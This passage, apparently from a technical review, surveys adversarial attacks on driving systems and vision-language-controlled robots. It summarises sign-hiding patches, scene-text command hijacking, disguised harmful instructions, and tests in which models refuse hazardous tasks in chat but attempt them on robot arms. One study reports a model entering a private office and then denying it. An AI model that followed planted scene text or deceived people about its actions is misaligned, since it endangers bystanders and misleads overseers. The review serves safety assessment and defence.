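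The zero violation rates for the original attacks depend on the system's settings. When Wang and colleagues made the car brake more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, the original FTE pattern caused violations at 35 mph in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system. The zero rates also do not hold for every object. In a similar test with pedestrians, an earlier patterned T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of runs before it was redesigned and about 82% afterwards.

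The simulation may also have favoured the car. Wang and colleagues deleted detections independently of one another, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so real misses tend to come in runs, and these runs cause a tracker to drop a sign.

### What later studies added

Later attacks targeted components beyond the detector. *ControlLoc* (2024) describes a pattern that misleads the tracker about where another vehicle is. In simulated drives with Apollo, the pattern caused collisions or needless emergency stops in 81.3% of runs on average. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe SlowTrack, an attack that floods perception with false boxes. Its main effect was to make each frame take too long to process, and it caused crashes in 95% of attempts.

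*AdROD* revisited SysAdv in 2026 with an outdoor trial and a closed-loop simulation. Outdoors, a printed patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres from the sign. It hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared from 40 km/h needs about 10 metres to stop, so it would probably have detected this sign in time.

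The simulated patch was more dangerous than the outdoor one. Without an attack, the undefended car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h, but with the patch its stopping performance worsened rapidly as speed increased. At 40 km/h, it missed more than 10% of stops even when the patch's brightness fully matched its surroundings. This difference from the outdoor results is a reason to check the patch's effect at each distance before relying on a simulated violation rate.

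Closed-loop testing also exposed a difference between two versions of the *AdROD* defence that had looked similar outdoors, where they reduced the average attack success rate to 2.5% and 5.8%. In the simulation, neither version missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the version that runs continuously still missed none, but the one that waits for a tracked sign to disappear occasionally started too late and missed a stop.

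### Experiments on small self-driving platforms

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested attacks on two small physical research vehicles, a Waveshare JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, and took their main measurements on the Yahboom. The vehicles drove at 1 to 2 metres per second, steering towards a point that a neural network predicted from a single camera's images. Each attack was tested in ten trials, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

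Steering deviation here is the difference between the steering command under attack and its average in normal driving. Its mean was 0.018 without an attack. It rose to 0.272 with the one-step image attack, 0.419 with PGD, and 0.274 when a projector put false lane lines on the road. Overwriting the steering command directly gave 0.723. Dropping camera frames reduced the frame rate by 74.8% but gave a deviation of only 0.083.

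The projector result is the most relevant to physical attacks, because the other attacks assumed the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software. The PGD result is hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues ran the attack on the vehicle's own processor, which cut the frame rate by 68.5%, so the steering error may partly reflect slow processing. They also allowed pixel values to change by about 57 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, far above the usual limit of 8. The attack's ten steps could cover only a tenth of the allowed change, so most of the change may have come from the random starting noise.

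The small effect of dropped frames may not carry over to a full-sized car. At about 7.5 frames a second, a vehicle at 2 metres per second travels 27 centimetres between frames, but a car at 30 mph travels 1.8 metres. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure lane departures or collisions, so their experiments show that attacks change steering on real hardware, but not how often the attacks would cause an accident.

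### Driving models without a separate detector

End-to-end driving models replace the separate modules with a single learned one, so they may have no tracker to compensate for a few bad frames, although they can learn to do something similar or work with a separate safety controller. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a busy 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator, attacking only the cameras.

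CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for a collision with a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. The table shows these scores with simulated blur, as if sound waves had disturbed the camera's stabiliser, and with coloured bands from severe electromagnetic interference.

| Frames attacked | Transfuser, blur | Interfuser, blur | Transfuser, interference | Interfuser, interference |
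|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 | 100 | 74.2 |
| 1 in 11 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 21.6 | 100 |
| 1 in 4 | 18.0 | 26.1 | 100 | 12.6 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 60.0 |

Blurring every frame severely impaired both models' driving, and Interfuser's average lane deviation rose from 0.14 to 5.13 metres. Blurring only one frame in 11, about twice a second, still reduced Transfuser's score to 36, which corresponds to two vehicle collisions.

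Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's generally smaller losses to its safety controller. Even without any attack, the controller made Interfuser so cautious that it ran out of time after completing 74.2% of the route. Its score could rise to 100 under interference simply because it finished the route.

The interference results follow no clear pattern. Transfuser had a perfect score when one frame in four was attacked but only 21.6 when one in 11 was. Sahu and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the bands happen to cover something important. The scores match the infractions of individual drives, so each setting may have been tested in only one drive, where a single chance collision changes the result by 40%.

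The combined score also does not show how a system failed. Transfuser scored close to zero with every frame blurred because it committed many infractions while completing 65% of the route. It also scored close to zero with interference in every frame, because it completed only 0.3% of the route, though without infractions. An assessor needs the infractions and the distance travelled as well as the score.

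*Off the Rails* (2026) tested a printed-style patch on end-to-end planners using recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. For the planner DiffusionDrive, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. On a single recorded drive, even a random texture had a 100% attack success rate against another planner, but the collision rate did not change, so the attack success rate was a poor measure of danger there.

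### Simulators, scenarios and real driving software

Closed-loop tests show consequences that a detector's score does not measure, but they have their own uncertainties. A simulator may render a printed pattern more clearly than a real camera would record it. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by using detection rates from real video, while Sahu and colleagues used simulated images throughout. Most studies also cover only a few scenes. After ten runs without a violation, the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate still extends to about 28%, and repeated runs at the same junction provide little evidence about other roads.

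The driving software may be unrepresentative too. Researchers often connect a few published models and leave out features that real systems use to tolerate errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo uses the prediction network attacked in earlier research only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Cars on sale use proprietary software that may, for instance, remember a sign after losing sight of it, so researchers cannot assume that a violation rate measured on Apollo applies to them.

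A test of one module can therefore overstate danger, as it did for the original stop sign patterns, but it can also understate it. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, a box displaced by 0.70 metres could still count as a correct detection, even though the error led to hard braking. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in ordinary tests of driving networks. Tests on fixed datasets missed many safety violations that appeared in closed-loop tests. They could not identify any situations in which dataset tests would be as accurate as closed-loop tests, so a good module score is not a sound reason to skip the closed-loop test.

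## Robots controlled by vision-language models

Like cars, robots that handle objects increasingly run on end-to-end models, and many of them also take instructions in ordinary language. An attacker may therefore have no object detector to fool, and testers usually count completed tasks instead of correct labels.

### From an image and a sentence to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot motion. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, write it as a function F: V × L → A, which takes an image from V and an instruction from L and returns an action in A. For a typical robot arm, the action is a list of seven numbers:

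(Δx, Δy, Δz, Δr₁, Δr₂, Δr₃, g).

The first three move the gripper, the next three rotate it, and g opens or closes it. The robot makes the movement, takes new images and repeats the cycle until it finishes the task or runs out of time.

Developers usually build a VLA from a language model joined to an image encoder, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, distinguish two families. Autoregressive models such as OpenVLA treat movements like words. They divide the range of each number into intervals, typically 256, and predict one interval after another, as a chatbot predicts the next word. Diffusion-based models such as π0 produce a short sequence of movements at once by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in steps. During training, π0 receives mixtures of the form

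A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

where A is a recorded movement, ε is random noise and τ runs from 0 to 1. It learns which direction leads from the noise to the recorded movement, given the images and the instruction.

A general vision-language model (VLM), such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, also takes text and images, but its developers did not build it specifically for robots. It can control a robot by writing a short program that calls ready-made functions for picking up and placing objects. Alternatively, it can look at new images after each step and state where the gripper should go next, while other software drives the motors. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) note in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, that one such model recently beat leading VLAs at manipulation. Because a VLM produces text, it can also explain a step or refuse a task.

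Both kinds of model can mistake one object for another, as a detector can, but because they are trained on text and images, they can also read. A conventional detector treats the writing on a poster as part of the poster's appearance, whereas a VLM can interpret it as a sentence. The model processes the image and the user's instruction together, with no firm boundary between words the user typed and words the camera recorded. An attacker can therefore use an image to give the robot an instruction as well as to make it misidentify an object.

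### Robustness to ordinary changes

Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. The four groups of tasks are Spatial, Object, Goal and Long (tasks with many steps). Many models complete more than 90% of the tasks under the original conditions.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed those conditions in seven ways and tested ten models, some of them variants of the same design. They moved the camera, started the arm in a different pose, added or moved objects, reworded the instruction, and changed the lighting, background textures or image quality. The table gives success rates for two of the models and the average drop across all ten.

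| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | Average fall, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | – |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 62 points |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60 points |
| Image noise and blur | 79.4% | 76.7% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 25 points |
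| Background textures | 78.5% | 92.4% | 23 points |

Fei and colleagues found that several models' success rates fell from about 95% to below 30% when the camera or the arm started in a different position. They chose the kinds of change in advance and did not search for the most damaging version of each, so the test measures natural robustness. The results still matter for security because anyone who can reach a camera can move it.

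A second camera on the robot's wrist helped when the main camera was moved. OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7% of tasks with a wrist camera, while a version without one completed 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's images with black frames, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks. When they blacked out every camera, success rates fell almost to zero.

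Further tests suggest that rewording has little effect on OpenVLA-OFT because the model largely ignores its instructions. It did about as well on the Object tasks with no instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues changed the requested item, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. The model had apparently learned which movement went with which scene. A stable score under altered inputs can therefore mean that a model does not use the input, as with the driving models that seemed robust to radar attacks because they relied on the camera.

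Guo and colleagues tested a wider range of 17 disturbances on LIBERO. Six affected the camera images, three the instruction, three the surroundings (such as an outside force on the arm), and five the movements the model had chosen. Performance was most sensitive to changes in the movements. Noise equal to 2.5% of the permitted range cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made it fail completely.

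This fits the result for starting poses, because both changes put the arm in positions absent from the demonstrations. A model trained only on recordings has had no practice at recovering. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of a mistake, and every step after the first mistake also goes wrong. A task of 100 steps then has about five bad steps on average, and a task of 200 steps has about 19, nearly four times as many. An attack on perception could exploit this by causing one small error early in a long task.

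One existing defence against visual disturbances, which finds and paints over distracting parts of the image, raised success under those disturbances by only 4.0 points on average and gave no improvement under other kinds. Guo and colleagues' method trains the model on disturbed inputs and disturbed movements, focusing on whichever disturbance currently does the most harm. It raised π0's average success rate on the simulated tasks by 12.6 points.

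The model was also tested on a real FR5 robot arm under four kinds of disturbance. When both models learned from 25 demonstrations, its success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's. With 100 demonstrations, the advantage was 30 points.

The 17 disturbances were again preset, but the training includes an adversarial search, which uses PGD to find the small change to a recorded movement that most increases the training loss. This prepares the model for bad movements, whereas the attacks on image files described earlier change what the model sees. The real-arm result is therefore good evidence that the method handles the kinds of disturbances tested, but weak evidence of how it would handle a patch designed to defeat it.

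In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) assembled 28 disturbances, 12 to the text and 16 to the images, and kept some of them out of training. Their method raised π0's success rate by up to 16.49 points under the disturbances used in training, but by up to 5.58 points under the others. The corresponding gains for OpenVLA were 12.60 and 7.77 points. An assessor should therefore ask which disturbances the developer used in training and test the robot on different ones.

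### Searching for the worst conditions

*Eva-VLA* searches for the most harmful changes that could occur by accident. Liu and colleagues varied three things in simulation: the orientation of objects, the position and brightness of a light, and the position of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, on the table. They did not design the picture. Their black-box search tries a batch of settings, keeps those that disrupt the robot most, and draws the next batch from similar settings.

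The search needs a score that shows when it is getting closer to a failure. Liu and colleagues used

−Σ cos(A_clean, A_adv) + λ · I_fail,

where A_clean and A_adv are the actions at the same step without and with the change. The cosine measures how closely the two actions point in the same direction, so the first term rises as the robot departs from its usual behaviour. A robot can depart from its usual path and still succeed, so I_fail equals 1 only if the task fails, and the large number λ makes a real failure count for much more than a detour.

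The table compares random settings with the worst that the search found for OpenVLA. The figures are failure rates.

| Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| Objects rotated, random | 48% | 53% | 45% | 77% | 56% |
| Objects rotated, searched | 71% | 79% | 83% | 98% | 83% |
| Lighting, random | 28% | 34% | 30% | 60% | 38% |
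| Lighting, searched | 55% | 48% | 59% | 89% | 63% |

Random lighting raised the average failure rate by about 15 percentage points and the search added another 25, so a test with random lighting alone would have missed most of the weakness. For rotated objects, random settings accounted for more than half of the increase.

Some of the failures may have little to do with perception. Liu and colleagues allowed objects to take any orientation, including lying on their side, and some orientations would make a task harder for any robot. A useful control would be to check whether a person operating the arm remotely could still complete the task.

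### Patches and objects that disrupt many tasks

An attacker may not know which task a warehouse robot will be doing. A universal attack uses one pattern for many tasks. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrapped such a pattern around a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres and placed the ball at random positions in a robot's workspace.

They optimised the pattern to make tasks fail, push the arm off its usual path and make it change direction abruptly. They had no access to the models' gradients, so they estimated the best change to the pattern by running a task once with a small random change and once with the opposite change. The search covered two VLAs, π0 and RDT, and took about a week on one high-end processor.

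On 13 simulated two-armed tasks, the ball reduced the two models' average success rates by 31.2% and 39.9%. In a harder setting with random lighting and clutter, success fell to 2.1% for RDT and 1.9% for π0, although the models would probably have failed some of those tasks without the ball. Yang and colleagues also tested the ball on a real two-armed robot and report a simulation-to-reality transfer rate of 81.4% to 82.2%.

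The ball might work only because it is an extra object in the scene. *LIBERO-Plus* found that adding ordinary objects reduced π0's success only slightly, which is some evidence against this. But its tasks were different, and a plain ball in the same place would be a better comparison.

A flat printed patch has also disrupted a real robot arm. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a patch that hijacks the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the image affects the output. On three tasks with a PiPER tabletop arm, the patch reduced the average success rate from 72.0% to 23.0%. This is one of the better-supported physical results for these models because the trial used 100 runs per condition, with random starting positions for the objects and varying camera distances and angles.

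The same paper proposes a defence that recovered much of the loss. With the patch present, the defended arm completed 74.0% of pick-and-place runs, compared with 79.0% without the patch. For stacking, which needs more precision, the defence raised success under attack from 14.0% to 58.0%. These figures are for the same patch that disrupted the undefended model, so they do not show how well the defence would work against an adaptive attack.

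In all of these trials, the attacker aimed to make a task fail. A success rate counts a dropped cup and an arm that swings into a person equally as failures. For a safety assessment, a tester would also need to record how hard the arm hit anything and whether it left its permitted workspace.

### Instructions written in the scene

Text in the scene can give an attacker more control, because the robot may follow it as a new instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", searches for wording that will change the model's decision and places it where the robot's camera will see it, for example on a sign. Its highest success rates were 95.5% for a drone tracking an object from the air, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for a drone choosing an emergency landing site. The attack also misled a small robotic car in physical trials.

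Attacks that use written signs need only legible text, not fine pixel patterns, so the camera effects that weaken many printed adversarial examples matter less. A sign that works on one model may also work on another, since both can read it. However, passers-by can read the sign too and may notice that it makes no sense.

The threat also depends on how strongly language influences the robot's model. A sign is unlikely to affect a VLA much if the model ignores even its user's instruction, as OpenVLA-OFT did in some tests. A better model that follows instructions closely could be easier to mislead with a sign, so progress on ordinary tasks may increase the risk.

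One defence uses a second call to a VLM to compare the robot's plan with the user's original command. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, reports that this check substantially reduced attacks that used text in the scene. If the user asked for a cup and the plan is to open a door, the mismatch is easy to spot. The check would not help when the robot has misidentified an object. If a model mistakes a bottle of bleach for juice, a plan to pour from that bottle still matches a request for a drink.

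The same survey reports that one such defence, RoboGuard, reduced the success rate of one kind of harmful instruction from 81.11% to 31.11%, but another kind, which disguises the request's harmful purpose, still succeeded 94.44% of the time. These attacks came through the user's instructions, not the camera, and a robot's developer has to defend both routes.

### Refusals in text and on a robot

Developers train general VLMs to refuse harmful requests, and a robot's maker might count this as a safeguard. Most of the evidence that this training works comes from chat. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026), a study by the robot-testing group Robocurve and the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether the same models still refuse when they control a robot arm.

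The robot's five hazardous tasks were stabbing "the thing that's not the bread" (a baby doll), putting a can of compressed air on a burner, putting a screwdriver into a toaster, putting a lithium power bank into water, and pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. When a user asked for written instructions, seven models refused 73% of the requests. When they saw camera images and directed the gripper in simulation, they refused 19%. On the real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials.

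Poor vision explains some of the fall in refusals. Two of the models described the doll as a bag, and one never recognised it as human-shaped. But when Sun and colleagues listed the objects by name in the simulation's prompt, the refusal rate was still 18%. With that list, the models never refused the burner, toaster or power bank tasks, although they had refused most of them in text. On the real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the ammonia and bleach in 21 of 22 trials and tried to pour in 18 of those 21.

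A refusal therefore requires the model to recognise the object, predict what could happen and determine that it should stop. A better camera helps only with recognition. The models also rarely switched from acting to refusing. Only 12 of 214 refusals came after the robot had started moving, and in 11 of those the warning sign had been visible in the first image.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a similar gap in December 2026, using a simulated robot and the five latest generally available Claude models. They presented six everyday situations first as written descriptions and then as scenes in which the model controlled the robot. In text, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. In the simulation, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable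 5.1 entered a private office and then denied it, even though it knew or suspected it had done so.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, and they warn that the figures are not real-world rates. Comparing the text and simulation results is more useful to an assessor than either figure alone, because it shows that a model with a good score in chat can run a robot much less safely than that score suggests.

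### Blurred and falsified camera images

Robocurve's *RoboSpoof* experiment, published in November 2026, changed only what the models could see. Antipov (2026) describes its design and results in a Russian news report, *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*. Five models took turns controlling a real two-armed robot using images from three cameras: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. After each movement, the model received new images and chose the next movement.

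All five tasks were hazardous, and the correct response was to refuse. They included stabbing a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster and making a person a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach. The researchers ran each task with clear images, with every image blurred, and with falsified images that made the hazard look harmless. The falsified images showed an apple in place of the doll, a pot in place of the toaster, and the names of ordinary drinks on the bottles of chemicals, while the real objects stayed where they were.

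| Images | Trials in which the model attempted the task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
| Falsified | 291 of 300 | 97% |

Blurred images led to 182 more attempts than clear images did, nearly as large an increase as the 210 from deliberately falsified images. Szegedy and colleagues, by contrast, found that random noise did far less damage to image classifiers than a much smaller designed change. The results differ because an attacker who wants a classifier to give a wrong label has to push the image towards that label. A model can be stopped from refusing just by hiding the reason to refuse, which almost any loss of detail can do.

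The two conditions also reveal different faults. When the model receives a clear picture of an apple, nothing in the image indicates that cutting is unsafe, and a person looking at the same screen would make the same mistake. Preventing that error requires protecting the camera feed or adding a second source of information. When the image is blurred, the blur is itself a warning because the object can't be identified, but the models went ahead in most trials.

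Gemini 4 Argon attempted only 45% of the tasks with blurred images, while the other four models attempted between 97% and 100%. This shows that a current model can be more cautious when its view is poor. With falsified images, Gemini 4 Argon attempted 85% of the tasks, and the other four attempted all of them if each model had an equal share of the trials.

The clear-image result looks much better than the 18% refusal rate that Sun and colleagues measured on a similar robot, but the two sets of real-robot trials shared only three models and some of their tasks. The earlier set included hazards that a model must infer, such as a pressurised can on a burner, and the models almost never refused those. The 27% is therefore not a general rate for hazardous requests.

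*RoboSpoof* measured attempts at harmful actions rather than injuries. The bottles and cups were empty and the electrical socket was not live. Another AI model judged whether each run counted as an attempt, and the researchers did not separately check where the objects ended up. A robot with badly blurred vision might miss the doll or spill the drink, so the risk of actual harm could rise less than the number of attempts.

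The falsified images were digital, so an attacker would need access to the camera feed to reproduce most of them. One exception is changing a bottle's label, which requires no access to the robot's software. Dirt, poor focus or condensation can also blur images without an attacker. But the researchers blurred the images from all three cameras, while a smudge on one lens would leave the other two clear. A test with one blurred camera would be closer to an ordinary fault.

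An assessor who relies on a model's refusals needs to know how they change as the image gets worse. A test could repeat the same hazardous tasks at several levels of blur and darkness, and include harmless tasks to check whether the robot simply refuses everything. Some hazards also depend on what happened earlier. *SayDo* (2026), a set of eleven robot safety tasks, includes one in which the robot holds a flammable aerosol over a hob it has just switched off. The current image may not show that the hob is still hot.

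According to Antipov, the researchers recommend safeguards that make the robot stop when it lacks information, even if the user tells it to continue. Such a safeguard could measure image quality separately rather than rely on the model's confidence, which attackers can manipulate. However, an attacker could then easily halt the robot by covering a lens. Stopping is usually safer for an arm holding a knife, but a drone in flight or a robot supporting a patient cannot simply stop.

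## Tests of cars on sale and the record of real incidents

Most closed-loop tests of attacks use research models or open-source driving software, so an assessor also needs evidence from cars on sale. Much of that evidence concerns traffic sign recognition, a driver assistance feature that reads road signs with a camera and displays them to the driver. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on this feature in four production cars, whereas earlier studies had each tested one. Wang also led the 2023 simulations in which hidden stop signs caused no violations until the team redesigned the attack.

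### Thirty attempts to hide a sign

The team borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, it labelled the cars C1 to C4 and said they were four of these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, which gave the team five functions to attack.

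Manufacturers keep this software secret, so Wang and colleagues used transfer attacks. They recreated RP2, SIB and FTE, the three sign-hiding methods from the 2023 simulations, because earlier experiments had shown that their patterns could transfer to other models. For each type of sign, they used each method to design one pattern on YOLOv5 and another on Faster R-CNN, both public detectors. With six patterns for each of the five functions, there were 30 combinations.

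The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, driving towards each sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. They did three runs for each combination. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or failed to display a speed limit as it passed the sign, which is when these cars normally show a new limit. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

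| Car | Remembers signs? | Patterns that hid the stop sign | Patterns that hid the speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | No | 0 of 6 | – |
| C2 | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Yes | – | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Yes | – | 0 of 6 |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, it worked in all three runs, so the overall success rate was six out of 90, or 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks. Part of the gap may come from Wang and colleagues' stricter test, which counted whole approaches to a sign, while earlier studies generally counted individual frames.

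The 6.67% average does not describe the risk to any of these cars. C2 missed the stop sign every time with two of the six patterns, and an attacker could rent the same model and try patterns until one worked. One of those two patterns came from RP2, whose original transfer success rate was only 18.9%, so a weak result on research models did not mean that a product was safe.

Three runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for three successes out of three is 29% to 100%, and for none out of three it is 0% to 71%. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably have given the same results, because the car gets several chances to read the sign in each run.

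The slow speed may matter more. A car covers 50 metres in about 22 seconds at 5 mph but in less than four seconds at 30 mph, so the tested cars had much longer to read the altered signs than they would on a normal road. The attacks might succeed more often at higher speeds.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. They counted every car sold by the five candidate brands but tested only one model from each of four of them. The estimate therefore depends on each brand using similar software in all its cars, which the tests do not show.

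### Cars that remember signs

To find out why most of the attacks had failed, the team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past the spot where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even after 60 seconds. These cars cleared a stop sign from the display only after passing the spot, and displayed a speed limit when they reached it. An ordinary object tracker typically drops an object within three seconds of losing sight of it.

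An attack that hides a sign from a car with this kind of memory has to work throughout the car's approach, because the car stores the sign after one successful reading. An attack that creates a false sign may need to work only once.

Sign memory does not fully explain the results. C1 had none and still resisted all six patterns, while C2 remembered stop signs but was the only car to miss one. Differences between the cars' perception models probably matter too, but Wang and colleagues could not examine the software to check.

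### From single frames to a whole approach

To account for sign memory, Wang and colleagues proposed two measures that researchers can calculate from a model's frame-by-frame results. They divide the distance d over which the model normally detects the sign into n equal sections. Let hᵢ be the share of frames in section i in which a hiding attack works, and aᵢ the share in which a false sign appears. If the car travels at speed v and needs a time t to store a sign, it gets k = d/(nvt) chances to do so in each section. The success rate for hiding a sign from the whole system is then

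SysHA = h₁ᵏ × h₂ᵏ × … × hₙᵏ,

and the success rate for making a false sign appear is

SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁)ᵏ × (1 − a₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − aₙ)ᵏ.

For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) that needs 0.1 seconds to store a sign gets 20 chances in 30 metres. If the 20 outcomes are independent, a hiding attack with a 90% chance of working each time has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of working all 20 times. Under the same assumption, a car with only a 10% chance of reading a false sign each time has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of reading it at least once.

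The 20 outcomes are unlikely to be independent on a real road, because neighbouring frames are so alike. If all 20 were always the same on any one approach, the hiding attack would work on 90% of approaches and the false sign on 10%. The real figures probably lie between these and the figures for independent outcomes.

The results also depend heavily on t, the time a car needs to store a sign. The parked-car test shows only that one second is enough, so Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. If t is one second, the car in the example gets only two chances to store the sign, and the hiding attack's success rate rises from 12% to 81%.

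Even so, the measures show that an average over frames can mislead. Suppose a hiding attack always works in one half of the approach and never in the other. Its average success rate is 50%, but the car still reads the sign on every approach.

Wang and colleagues applied the measures to three stop sign attacks, RP2, FTE and SIB, on the research detectors for which the attacks were first designed. RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average but had a SysHA of 6.6%. The corresponding figures were 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE, and 87.1% and 45.1% for SIB. When the team transferred SIB to six other detectors, its SysHA was 12.4%, but a version designed to create a false stop sign had a SysAA of 64.2%.

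These figures are calculations, not tests of cars. They suggest that a car's memory protects it when signs are hidden but makes it more vulnerable to false signs, so an assessor should ask for tests of both.

### False signs and earlier tests of single cars

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested false signs on two production cars from unnamed leading brands. They used an image generator to make posters that look like advertisements or street art but that sign recognition systems detect as road signs. They designed the posters on public models, without access to the cars' software. The target signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and, on one car, "Children Crossing".

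The team drove past ten times in each scenario, with the poster either directly ahead or to one side, while a passenger watched the display. Between passes, they moved the car away and made sure the sign was no longer in its memory. The false sign appeared in 97% of passes overall.

This result fits the prediction that making a car detect a false sign is easier than hiding a real one, although the two studies used different patterns and test conditions. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the altered image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. A control poster with similar shapes and colours but no adversarial design would show whether the cars misread that too.

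Ma and colleagues recorded only what the cars displayed. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could lead to a collision if the car braked automatically, but would matter much less if only the number on the dashboard changed.

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tested a production car's sign reader by driving the car past a mixture of ordinary and altered speed limit signs on a test track. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the sign reader, and they did so on almost every lap.

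But the team had picked those signs from about 1,500 designs. They displayed the designs on a television, photographed them from various angles, kept about 100 that reliably fooled a second classifier, and chose the final set by hand. The 40% therefore reflects what a patient attacker can achieve rather than how often a typical pattern works.

Morgulis and colleagues also defined success differently from Wang and colleagues. They counted an attack as successful if the car displayed the wrong speed limit they had chosen or if the system froze for about a minute. If the car ignored the sign, they counted the attack as a failure, whereas Wang and colleagues would have counted it as a success because the driver would not have seen the speed limit.

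In other early work, Tencent's Keen Security Lab triggered a Tesla's automatic wipers by displaying noise on a screen in front of the car. The lab also found that stickers on the road could create a false lane, but Morgulis and colleagues note that it had not demonstrated this in real driving.

The FTE attack, published in 2022, reportedly hid a sign from a production car whose model was not disclosed. Each attack was tried only once, and when Wang and colleagues recreated the method, it failed on all four cars they tested. A success on one car proves that an attack is possible but is little evidence that it would work on other models.

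### What incident databases record

Tests by researchers do not show whether anyone else has attacked a vehicle's perception, but incident databases might. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The largest, a monitor run by the OECD, had more than 16,600 entries as of July 2026. Several of the collections also include ethical problems and ordinary failures, so their totals are not counts of attacks. Most rely on media articles instead of reports from the organisations involved.

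The rules for inclusion can also change. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project with more than 1,500 entries, reclassified some incidents as "issues" after it updated its definition of an incident. Its total may therefore change from one year to the next even if incidents happen just as often.

An assessor needs to know whether somebody caused a perception failure on purpose. Bieringer and colleagues recommend recording the attacker's malicious intent, since a security incident requires an attacker, and their definition also requires harm. If somebody holds up a stop sign as a prank and a car brakes without hitting anything, the act is deliberate but would not count as a security incident, because it involves neither malice nor harm. An attacker could still exploit the same behaviour. An assessor should therefore record pranks separately from both confirmed attacks and unintended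 failures.

*SoK: How Artificial-Intelligence Incidents Can Jeopardize Safety and Security* (May, Krüger and Leich, 2024) covers 240 incidents from 2014 to 2023, selected from four databases. It classifies each as misbehaviour, where the system did not act as intended, or misuse, where somebody used it wrongly in a technical or ethical sense.

| What the incident put at risk | Incidents | Misbehaviour | Misuse |
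|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 132 | 123 | 9 |
| Security only | 62 | 31 | 31 |
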